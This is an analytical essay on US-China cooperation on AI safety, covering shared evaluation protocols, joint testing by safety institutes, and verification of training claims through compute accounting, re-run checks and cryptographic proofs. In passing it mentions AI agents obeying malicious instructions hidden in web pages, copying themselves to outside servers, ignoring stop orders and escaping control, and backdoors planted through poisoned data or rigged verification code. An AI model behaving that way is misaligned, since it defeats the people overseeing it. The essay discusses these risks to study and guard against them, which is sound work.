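### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues suggest four risks to consider before rivals work together on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, or it could help the rival in particular. It could expose secrets about other subjects, such as the weak points of a country's power grid. It could also let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

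The first two risks are easy to confuse. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory together find a better way to correct a model's mistakes, and both adopt it. Models improve in both countries, but the gap between them stays about the same. If the American laboratory already knew the method and explained it to the Chinese one, only the Chinese models would improve. Someone who fears criminals with powerful models might object to the joint research, while someone who wants to protect the American lead would object mainly to the American laboratory sharing its method.

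The paper considers these risks in four areas: verification research, protocols (written procedures such as safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents), infrastructure (the software and computers that safety researchers use), and evaluation methods.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
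| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification rates well because a verifier only confirms or refutes an existing claim. Checking whether a developer used a particular data set yields only a yes or a no, while trying to discover what data the developer used might reveal something valuable. The two sides can also agree in advance on which claims to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The ratings are a little worse in the last two columns because inspectors and verification equipment create their own risks.

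Protocols get the lowest risk rating throughout. Writing them mostly involves organizing existing knowledge and doesn't require access to anyone's model. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favor their own products. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese participants largely pushed through an international body and China then enforced on foreign companies, but they consider such misuse the exception.

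The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what the partners build. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are software for testing models, and using them reveals very little. A shared cluster of advanced chips is more worrying, because a partner could use it to train a dangerous model instead of running safety experiments. American chip controls would probably rule out such a cluster.

Evaluation methods are difficult to share because the techniques that elicit a model's full abilities can also improve products. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step," and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Tests for biological or cyber dangers can also require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret.

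These ratings are the authors' judgments and do not estimate how likely or severe the harms would be. Two authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes dialogues with Chinese scientists, so a skeptical official might want a second opinion. The ranking still seems right, because each step down the table from protocols to infrastructure gives the partner more access to something they could misuse or learn from.

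### What participants can safely discuss

In *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Guest and Williams (2024) look for dialogue topics that carry little risk of two kinds of leak. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build systems with military or other dangerous uses, or reveal, against their government's wishes, how capable their country's systems already are.

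The second kind is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer mentions that her company has begun testing whether its model can help design toxins. Her listeners may conclude that the company has a reason to worry, even though she has said nothing about how the model works. They might draw the same conclusion if she said the company had suddenly tightened its safeguards.

Guest and Williams consider it fairly safe to discuss how developers carry out audits, what each country has learned from regulating AI, and what compliance with a red line would mean in practice. They also pick out three areas of technical research that should do little to make models more useful:

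- multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when AI systems interact;
- power aversion, or keeping a system from acquiring money or influence that its task does not require;
- anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system behaves strangely or receives an input unlike anything in its training.

The first of these may need cooperation more than the others. If American and Chinese trading agents set off a market crash by reacting to each other, neither developer could have found the problem by testing its own agent alone.

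For evaluations, the paper separates offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, from evasive ones, such as copying oneself to a server outside the developer's control. Sharing methods for testing evasive abilities seems safer, since a government gains little from a model that escapes its own supervision. Guest and Williams concede, however, that METR's tests of whether agents can copy themselves could help people build better agents. The skills an agent needs to copy itself, such as renting a server, installing software and fixing its own errors, are also useful for ordinary work.

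Filters that block harmful requests raise another difficulty that the four risks do not really cover. They add nothing to a model's abilities, but they could be turned to censorship. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values," and engineers could adapt a method for recognizing questions about nerve agents to recognize criticism of the government. Chinese companies already filter political content, so a foreign method might add little, but an American laboratory would reasonably want to know what the recipient meant to block.

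### What the two countries' documents have in common

A practice is easier to share if both countries already want it. To see where the two countries agree, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They gathered the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages into topics by hand. Two authors then separately rated the overlap between the countries' views on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Strong meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate meant partial agreement with important differences, and weak meant that the two sides mostly understood or emphasized different things.

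| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing and registration |
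| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The strong agreement is on rather undemanding subjects, such as reliability and consulting experts, which few governments would oppose. The areas of moderate agreement are more useful, because the differences within them show what a joint project would have to settle.

Evaluations are hard to share when the two countries test for different things. A benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put hazardous chemicals under "content security," alongside gambling and pornography, so testers looked for forbidden output. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was concerned with how much a model would help a weapon maker beyond what they could find elsewhere. A model that recites a dangerous passage from a common textbook could therefore fail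 the Chinese kind of test but pass the American kind. Outside audits present a similar problem. American companies had promised independent testing of their systems, whereas an Alibaba paper treated a neutral third party as an option for companies that could not do the testing themselves.

The weak overlap on risk assessments and disclosure suggests that a common form for reporting safety tests would be hard to agree on. Both countries want users to know more about AI systems, but they seem to differ on what developers should tell other outsiders. The paper does not explain why it rates the overlap as weak, so it is hard to know how serious the disagreement is.

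Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how often people working separately put a passage in the same category. They relied on discussion and spot checks, and another team might draw the line between moderate and weak elsewhere. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Biden's order, which Trump revoked in 2025, was prominent among them. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. The paper therefore partly compares documents from the Biden administration with documents from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

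The results still have some use without the order. The two countries may even be closer on dangerous capabilities now than in 2024, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since published tests for the dangers that the American testing center focuses on.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests related to national security, and that standards bodies work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for commercial products. This division makes sense because an American and a Chinese company that both sell software to a bank in Jakarta have a commercial reason to agree on how to test it, and can do so without discussing weapons.

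### Two teams, one model and two scores

Suppose an American team and a Chinese team agree to test the same thing. They download the same open-weight model and give it the same 200 tasks. The model solves 60 tasks (30 percent) in the Chinese team's test and 84 (42 percent) in the American team's.

Some difference is likely by chance, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, a measure of its uncertainty, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. It gives about 3.2 percentage points for the Chinese score and 3.5 for the American one. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, or about 4.8 points, so the 12-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors. If the teams had really run the same test, chance would produce a gap this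 large about once in 85 comparisons.

If anything, this calculation overstates how easily chance could explain the gap, because it treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples. Both teams used the same tasks and would find many of the same ones easy or hard. Suppose both teams solved 50 of the same tasks. Then the American team alone solved 34 and the Chinese team alone solved 10. The difference of 24 has a standard error of about √44, or 6.6 tasks, so the gap increases to 3.6 standard errors.

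The teams can be fairly sure they did something differently, but they cannot tell what from the scores. If a safety framework required a developer to halt a release at 40 percent, one team's result would block the release and the other's would allow it. Each government might suspect the other's team of trying to get the answer it wanted.

A shared protocol would have to remove such differences before the teams start. They should first confirm that they have the same version of the model, at the same numerical precision, since developers often round a model's parameters to save memory. The protocol would then have to fix at least these things:

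- **Prompt language.** The teams use the same wording, in English, Chinese or both, and translate file names and tool descriptions consistently.
- **Sampling.** They agree on the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and on the number of attempts at each task.
- **Tool access.** They give the model the same programs, internet access, and limit on the length of its work.
- **Elicitation effort.** They spend the same time improving the prompts, on practice tasks outside the 200, and agree whether anyone may retrain the model.
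- **Scoring.** They define success, choose who judges it, and decide how to count partial success and technical failures.

Two teams can report very different scores for the same model, both correct, depending on how many attempts they allow and how they count them. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt, its average score will be about 30 percent however often a team repeats the test. But if the team counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 83 percent.

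### What government institutes learned by testing together

Government institutes have already run into these problems. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the Singaporean team first got 89.9 percent and the American team 96.4 percent, even though both had given the model the same eight worked examples.

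The institutes shared their code and output logs and reviewed the transcripts together. They found that their programs had read the model's answers differently and had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. When the teams matched these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, showing that the testing software had caused almost all of the gap.

For a reading test, the institutes deliberately prepared the model in different ways. The British team used basic instructions and scored 73.3 on a measure that combines precision and completeness. Singapore's team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time on the prompts, and scored 82.7. This is good evidence for standardizing elicitation effort, because the scores differed by more than nine points even though the teams had no political reason to want a high or low score.

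The network kept working, though its membership changed. Early in 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise on whether results change with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). At a meeting in San Diego that December, the members confirmed a new name and mandate centered on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

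The third exercise was about AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists neither the United States nor China among the participants. But the teams that ran the cyber tests used code that the American testing center had published. A Chinese laboratory could use the same code without joining the network or asking permission.

One part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, in English and eight other languages. Translation caused the testers more trouble than it had with ordinary chatbots. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the address book the agent had to search, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to safety. With 156 tasks per language, three such failures moved the score by about two percentage points.

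Scoring the agents' behavior was also difficult. Two AI models served as judges. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but for Mandarin both were stricter. An American team testing in English and a Chinese team testing in Mandarin could therefore get different scores from the same AI judge, even if the agent behaved identically. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

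In the cyber tests, by contrast, British, European and Australian teams changed one setting at a time and found that most changes made no substantial difference. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect. Higher temperatures worsened one model's results but not the other's, and doubling the limit on the agent's work barely helped. This suggests that a protocol could leave some settings unspecified. But the tools overlapped, so an agent without one could often use another. The models also failed most tasks on the harder of the two benchmarks, which left little room for any setting to lower their scores.

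Seah and colleagues offer firmer guidance on repeated attempts. On the easier benchmark, one model had a mix of successes and failures across its ten attempts on 49 percent of the tasks, and the other model did on 57 percent. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so five attempts per task would be a sensible starting point.

### A first protocol for American and Chinese teams

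None of these exercises tested whether rivals could work together. When the Singaporean and American results differed in 2024, the teams met weekly and shared their code. Doing the same with a partner at a listed Chinese university would be much harder for an American team, and its members might not believe the partner's explanation for differing results.

The teams could avoid part of this problem by publishing all their code, prompts and transcripts. Either team could then look for the cause of a gap between their results without a private exchange, and usually without an export license. The work would be closer to coordination than to collaboration, but two teams that never talk would probably take longer to find a mistake.

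Publishing everything makes sense only if the tasks are fairly harmless. One suitable subject is whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file. The third joint exercise included tasks that test this, some from public collections, and the American center tested DeepSeek's models for the same weakness. Developers in both countries have customers who want agents to resist these attacks. A criminal could learn something from the published examples, but much less than from a transcript about making a pathogen.

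Elicitation would remain the hardest thing to agree on. The teams could limit themselves to published techniques and a fixed number of hours, say 20, to make their scores comparable and keep any unpublished techniques private. But the result would only show how the model behaves after that much effort, and an attacker who spent a month on it might do far better. The protocol would therefore be good for checking whether two teams measure the same thing, but much less useful for showing that a model is safe.

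### Safety methods that improve products

A harder objection is that once the two sides find a fault, many methods for fixing it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make the model more capable. An American laboratory can't easily explain how to make a model safer without also explaining how to make it a better product. If its engineers show a Chinese colleague how to collect better human ratings of refusals, the colleague can use the same technique to collect better ratings of computer code.

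Other methods raise the same problem. Guest and Williams note that interpretability research seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. Bucknall and colleagues add that safety research can make a system more usable without making it more intelligent. For example, an army might refuse to deploy an agent that sometimes ignores an order to stop. If American researchers helped fix that fault, the army would have a more useful weapon, though also one less likely to cause accidents.

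This also weakens the case for sharing supposedly low-risk methods such as anomaly detection. A bank, for example, is more likely to buy an AI system that warns its operators when something is wrong. Guest and Williams admit that many technical insights about safety probably spread at least some capability, and they leave open how to weigh this against the benefit. Neither they nor Bucknall and colleagues measure the effect for any method.

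Two replies are partly convincing. First, withholding a method achieves little if the other side already has it, and researchers in both countries have published work on learning from human feedback. Second, a country can benefit when its rival's systems are safer. If a Chinese AI agent escaped its owner's control, it could damage American computers, so the United States might accept somewhat better Chinese products in return for agents that reliably stop when told to. This is also the reasoning behind sharing the nuclear lock, but it is harder to apply here because nobody knows how much better the products would become.

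A company would probably not share an unpublished training method with obvious commercial value, since that would help a competitor. It has much less reason to withhold a testing protocol. A competitor that used the protocol might learn that its agent obeyed one hidden malicious instruction in three, but it would still have to work out how to fix the problem. Developers tend to work toward any score that people compare. That would be a serious drawback for a test of weapon-making ability, but users in both countries would gain if American and Chinese companies competed to make their agents ignore malicious instructions.

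## Verification: checking claims without revealing secrets

A published protocol would let an American and a Chinese team compare tests of a model that both can download. Checking a claim about a closed model or a data center is harder, because one side has to reveal something it would prefer to hide. Researchers are trying to minimize how much it has to reveal.

### Confirming a claim and discovering a fact

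Rivals can more easily let each other confirm a stated claim than search for new facts, because they can agree beforehand on what to check. Suppose a Chinese laboratory states that it trained an unreleased model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. An American inspector who confirms this learns only what the laboratory had already decided to tell her. If she instead tested the model's capabilities, she might discover that it is unusually good at finding software flaws, which would interest American intelligence agencies.

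*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a statement by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that governments might want to check. An operator might claim that its chips only run finished models and do no training, or that the model it uses is the one that passed certain tests.

Checks meant only to confirm a claim can also reveal new information. Ten yes-or-no questions about the size of a training run, each halving the range of possible answers, would narrow that range about a thousandfold. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of claims as well as their content. Bucknall and colleagues add that formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties unknown even to the developer.

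*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For computing that an operator declares, a verifier has to check that models and their outputs came from the stated computation, and that they have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of weapons knowledge. The other two tasks are checking for hidden computing in known data centers and in secret ones. None of the three technical methods described below does all four tasks.

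### Accounting for computing power

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator declares its chips, and inspectors count them and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. The operator also logs what each chip did and when. The verifier checks the log and adds up the chip time that remains unexplained. If that total is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it did not use the declared chips for one.

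For example, take a data center with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this maximum. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, which gives:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations, this data center could complete a forbidden run in about a month. If the operator could account for 95 percent of the chip time, a forbidden run on the remaining 5 percent would take about 19 months.

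These figures depend heavily on the assumed 40 percent. An operator that secretly achieved 60 percent would get 1.5 times as many operations. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best use an operator could make of its chips is an open research problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that several small data centers could train one model together, so inspectors could not safely ignore them.

Accounting reveals how many chips an operator has, where they are, and how heavily they are used. Companies may consider this information sensitive, but it is much less valuable than a model's weights. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Checking the log is harder, because the verifier needs evidence of what the chips did.

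An electrical sensor could provide some of this evidence. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to permitted activity (answering users' requests and sitting idle). The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted activity, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

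The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The test was fairly easy, since the model was tiny by current standards and nobody adjusted the disguises to fool this detector.

A dishonest operator could tamper with the recordings of permitted work that the verifier makes on the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 he used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all the hidden training in one of his test runs and raised no alarm.

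### Re-running parts of a training record

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. A developer can save a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used between snapshots. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how a verifier could use such a record without repeating the whole training run, which would cost as much as the original:

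1. The developer gives the verifier a hash of each snapshot and each batch of data. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change, but that nobody can turn back into the data.
2. Once the record is complete, the verifier picks some segments at random, each running from one snapshot to the next.
3. The developer supplies the snapshots and data for those segments, and the verifier checks that they match the hashes.
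4. The verifier repeats the training from the first snapshot of each segment and checks that it leads to the second.

If 1 percent of the segments are false, the probability that 300 randomly chosen segments are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The verifier therefore has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false segment. The length of the record hardly affects this chance as long as it has many more than 300 segments.

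If a share p of entries is false, k random checks find at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to records of a data center's network traffic. They calculate that 3,200 checks would detect 0.1 percent misreporting with 96 percent probability. Detecting a tenth as much misreporting with the same probability would take roughly ten times as many checks.

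The 95 percent figure assumes that the developer cannot predict the verifier's choices or change the record afterward. It also assumes that every false segment fails the re-run. If only half of them failed, the chance of catching the developer would fall to about 78 percent. Genuine segments must also pass. If one genuine segment in 100 failed by accident, an honest developer would have the same 95 percent chance of failing at least one check.

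Random checks are poor at finding a single lie. If one segment out of 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it only 3 percent of the time. This may be acceptable if the verifier is looking for a large hidden training run, but a single batch of poisoned data might be enough to plant a backdoor in a model.

Honest developers can fail the re-running test by accident, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these small differences can grow during training. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes another way of checking training, notes that exact repetition is difficult in training setups built for speed. Its method accepts small differences up to a limit based on those that honest training produces. A generous limit protects honest developers but makes cheating easier. Researchers have also shown that forged records could pass the original version of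 the re-running test.

Decoupling probably makes claims about training harder to verify. Two teams can match each other's results most easily if they use the same kind of chip, but export controls push Chinese laboratories toward domestic ones. A Chinese verifier might therefore have to repeat an American company's training on chips that round numbers differently, and would struggle to tell whether a mismatch came from rounding or from a false record.

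The basic version of this method also reveals too much for rivals to use. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) assumes that the developer hands over the full training record, and says that practical versions will have to protect the developer's secrets.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this between the United States and China. Imagine that American inspectors want to check a Chinese data center:

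- Devices on its network cables hash all the traffic that goes in and out. Only the hashes go to the Americans, and the Chinese operator keeps the data.
- A simple glass splitter sends the operator a copy of everything the Americans receive, so it can check that the devices send nothing else.
- When the Americans choose some hashes at random, the operator puts the matching data into a sealed room on its own site.
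- In that room, an American-controlled and a Chinese-controlled computer each repeat the work. They release a result only if they agree.

With devices at the edge of a data center, neither country has to trust the other's chips. This is a major advantage because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The devices cannot stop secret training inside the data center, but they are meant to keep the results from getting out over the network.

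Re-running 300 of 10,000 segments would take about 3 percent as much computing as the training itself, and storing the record would add a further cost. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the network devices would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the data center if they monitor only its outside connections. Cankaya's target for the whole system is below 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 percent.

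The method is not ready for use between governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that techniques for proving how a developer trained a model still need research and development. But engineers have started to build parts of the system. Amodo is working on a pilot that combines network devices with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes its results, including the failures.

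### Proving a computation with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights, which commits it to those weights without disclosing them. Software then turns each step of the computation into equations. The verifier sends random challenges, and the developer's answers must be consistent with the equations and the fingerprint. If the developer changed the weights or the computation, at least one answer will almost certainly be wrong.

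*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to prove how well a model does on a test. First, the auditor decides how to score the test, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the questions only after both steps, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model and returns the score with a proof.

A Chinese company could use such a proof to show an American agency how its closed model did on a safety test without sharing the weights. However, the company would see the questions, so the agency could not safely reuse a private test. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret. The proof covers a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers, and this copy might behave slightly differently from the original.

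Proofs are quick to check but take a lot of computation to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system needs almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a single 2,048-token text correctly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters. Proving one step of a form of fine-tuning that uses little computation takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for full training, proving the 30-day run described above would take about 80 years on the same hardware.

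Liang and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving only the finished model's score, not how the developer trained it. They report that generating a proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token text, and checking it takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately, so a complete proof could take longer. Xia and colleagues also list a much faster system that can keep up with a chatbot's normal output, but the only source for its speed is the vendor's blog.

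For now, cryptographic proof suits small models and narrow claims. Cankaya treats it as a possible replacement for the sealed room once it becomes practical. Trusted hardware, in which a protected part of the chip certifies what the chip ran, is a faster alternative. Xia and colleagues point out that users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese agency is unlikely to trust an Nvidia chip's certification of an American model.

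### The dangers of building these tools together

Bucknall and colleagues rated verification as one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, but a partner might hide a flaw in the verification software that would let it feign compliance later. For example, the program that compares snapshots could accept any segment that contains a certain pattern of numbers. The country that knew the pattern could then cheat whenever it liked.

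Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This works well for software, since the partner would have to fool every outside expert who reads the code. The two sides would still have to check that the machines in the data center run the published version. Open code helps less with hardware. Cankaya notes that researchers have hidden flaws in chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He proposes that each side repeat the work on its own computers.

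Openness also carries a risk, because a government that knows the full design can build a replica and practice attacking it in secret. Cankaya acknowledges this, but argues that to cheat undetected on the real system, the government would have to get past every layer of protection at once, every time.

Inspectors pose a different risk, because they may learn about a data center's security while counting its chips. They would see where guards stand, which locks the doors have, and perhaps which equipment is vulnerable. Cankaya proposes sensors that send nothing except an alarm, and inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch each other. These measures would reduce the risk, but his system still needs people to inspect the cables and equipment.

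None of this helps if a government keeps chips at undeclared sites. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared hardware from the scope of their design. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls finding undeclared facilities a critical challenge for any agreement that restricts advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret buildings. They note that export controls help with this by concentrating chips in fewer countries. But the controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and the United States can see less of that supply chain.

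People may be the best available source on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence, which need little new technology. It is uncertain how well these methods would work, especially where a government can punish an engineer who talks to foreigners. Without such sources, well-designed tools at the declared sites could make an agreement look safer than it is.

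Even a real discrepancy may be hard to interpret, since a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a disk failure, or a bug in the checking software. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse makes cheating easy. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that will end in a clear finding of error or bad faith.

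### Separate research in the two countries

American and Chinese institutions appear to have published no technical work on these methods together. Xia, Xu and Wang all work at Shenzhen University. Liang and colleagues work at Peking University, two universities in Singapore, and a subsidiary of China Telecom. The researchers who designed the network devices with Cankaya list no Chinese institution, and Baker and colleagues work in the United States and Britain.

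The recent Chinese papers are about cryptographic proofs, while most of the Western ones are about network devices, sensors, and inspections. The sample is small, but this difference may be useful, since a joint project could combine the two approaches. Each group can already read the other's work, so they would gain more from trying to break each other's systems. A method that only its inventors have tested is unlikely to reassure a rival.

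People in both countries have asked for this kind of work. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted international teams to develop and stress-test verification methods. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the U.S. government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Amodo presents verification technology as a way for the United States and China to do so.

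In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published in August, Dong (2026) urged scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific project. Dong is an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs the dialogue with Brookings. Dong argues that governments should not wait for trust before they cooperate, because verification reduces the need for it. This is persuasive, but Dong makes the technology sound more mature than it is. Cryptography can already prove some things about a model without revealing its weights, but it currently requires too much computation for routine use on the largest models.

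### A small joint trial

A first trial could use a small model with no commercial value. An American and a Chinese university team would each train an open model of about a billion parameters on public text, using published code. Each would save enough snapshots to divide its training record into 1,000 segments, and send the snapshots' hashes to the other team. Nobody would have to enter a working data center. The exchange would usually need no export license because everything is public. A foundation could pay, since American federal grants may not fund work with listed Chinese institutions.

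To test whether the method catches cheating, a referee, perhaps at a university in Singapore, would secretly tell each team either to falsify ten segments or to leave the record alone. A team might falsify a segment by training on text other than what it declared. The teams would then choose 300 segments of each record at random. To prevent either team from controlling the choice, each would commit to a secret number, and then they would reveal and combine the two numbers. The chance of picking at least one of the ten false segments is about 97 percent, slightly higher than in the earlier example because the record is short and no segment is picked twice.

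Each team would re-run the chosen segments of the other's record on its own chips. If possible, the Chinese team should do some of these runs on Chinese-made chips, because differences between chips could be the main practical obstacle to verification between the two countries. The teams would have to agree on a tolerance for small numerical differences before they start. Otherwise, a team that got an awkward result could adjust the tolerance to remove it.

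The trial should also test secrecy. The referee could give each team a made-up secret, such as a random number that determines one of its training settings. The other team would try to recover it from the hashes and the output of the re-runs. For this test, the re-runs would have to take place on isolated computers that report only whether a segment passed, as in Cankaya's sealed room. Each team could also prove its model's score on a short public test using the method of Liang and colleagues, who report 41 to 59 seconds for the main operations in models of about this size.

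Finally, the teams would publish the code and offer rewards for finding flaws. They would report how many false segments they caught, how many genuine ones failed the check, how much extra computing the method required, and how much of the made-up secrets leaked. Like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the trial would test a measuring method without involving the parties' real secrets. It would not test whether the method could detect hidden chips, and a government would have stronger reasons to cheat than two university teams. But if the teams could not tell honest training from false training on a small public model, the governments would have little reason to try the method on a secret one.

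## The government talks of 2024 to 2026 and the incident channel

Two university teams could run such a trial by themselves, but only governments can open a data center to inspectors or promise to warn each other about an accident. American and Chinese officials have done little of this so far. They met once in 2024 to discuss AI, and their presidents agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons that autumn. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped until 2026. In September of that year, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

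### Geneva and Lima

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the two governments' statements afterward, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. This fits Hass's complaint that the two sides came expecting different agendas.

There was no second round, probably in part because of the mismatch in Geneva. The timing was also bad. The United States elected a new president less than six months after the talks, and Chinese officials had little reason to negotiate details with an administration that might soon be gone.

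In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this agreement. The talks may have helped, though the principle was already American policy.

The Lima statement committed the two governments to little, since it neither defined control nor included a way to verify it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He wants to bring in Britain, France and Russia and work out which uses are acceptable. The details matter because a person can make the final decision and still depend on a machine. If software misreads satellite data and reports a missile launch that never happened, a president with ten minutes to respond has only formal control.

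### Beijing and Washington, 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The ministry did not describe the dialogue's scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a broader agenda, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off."

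Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. In September the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the session, 聯合新聞網 reports. The ministry was presumably counting only meetings under the trade mechanism, since the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva.

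Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in four sentences. In both accounts, the governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, meet again in November (the White House wrote "by November"), and create a communication channel for incidents.

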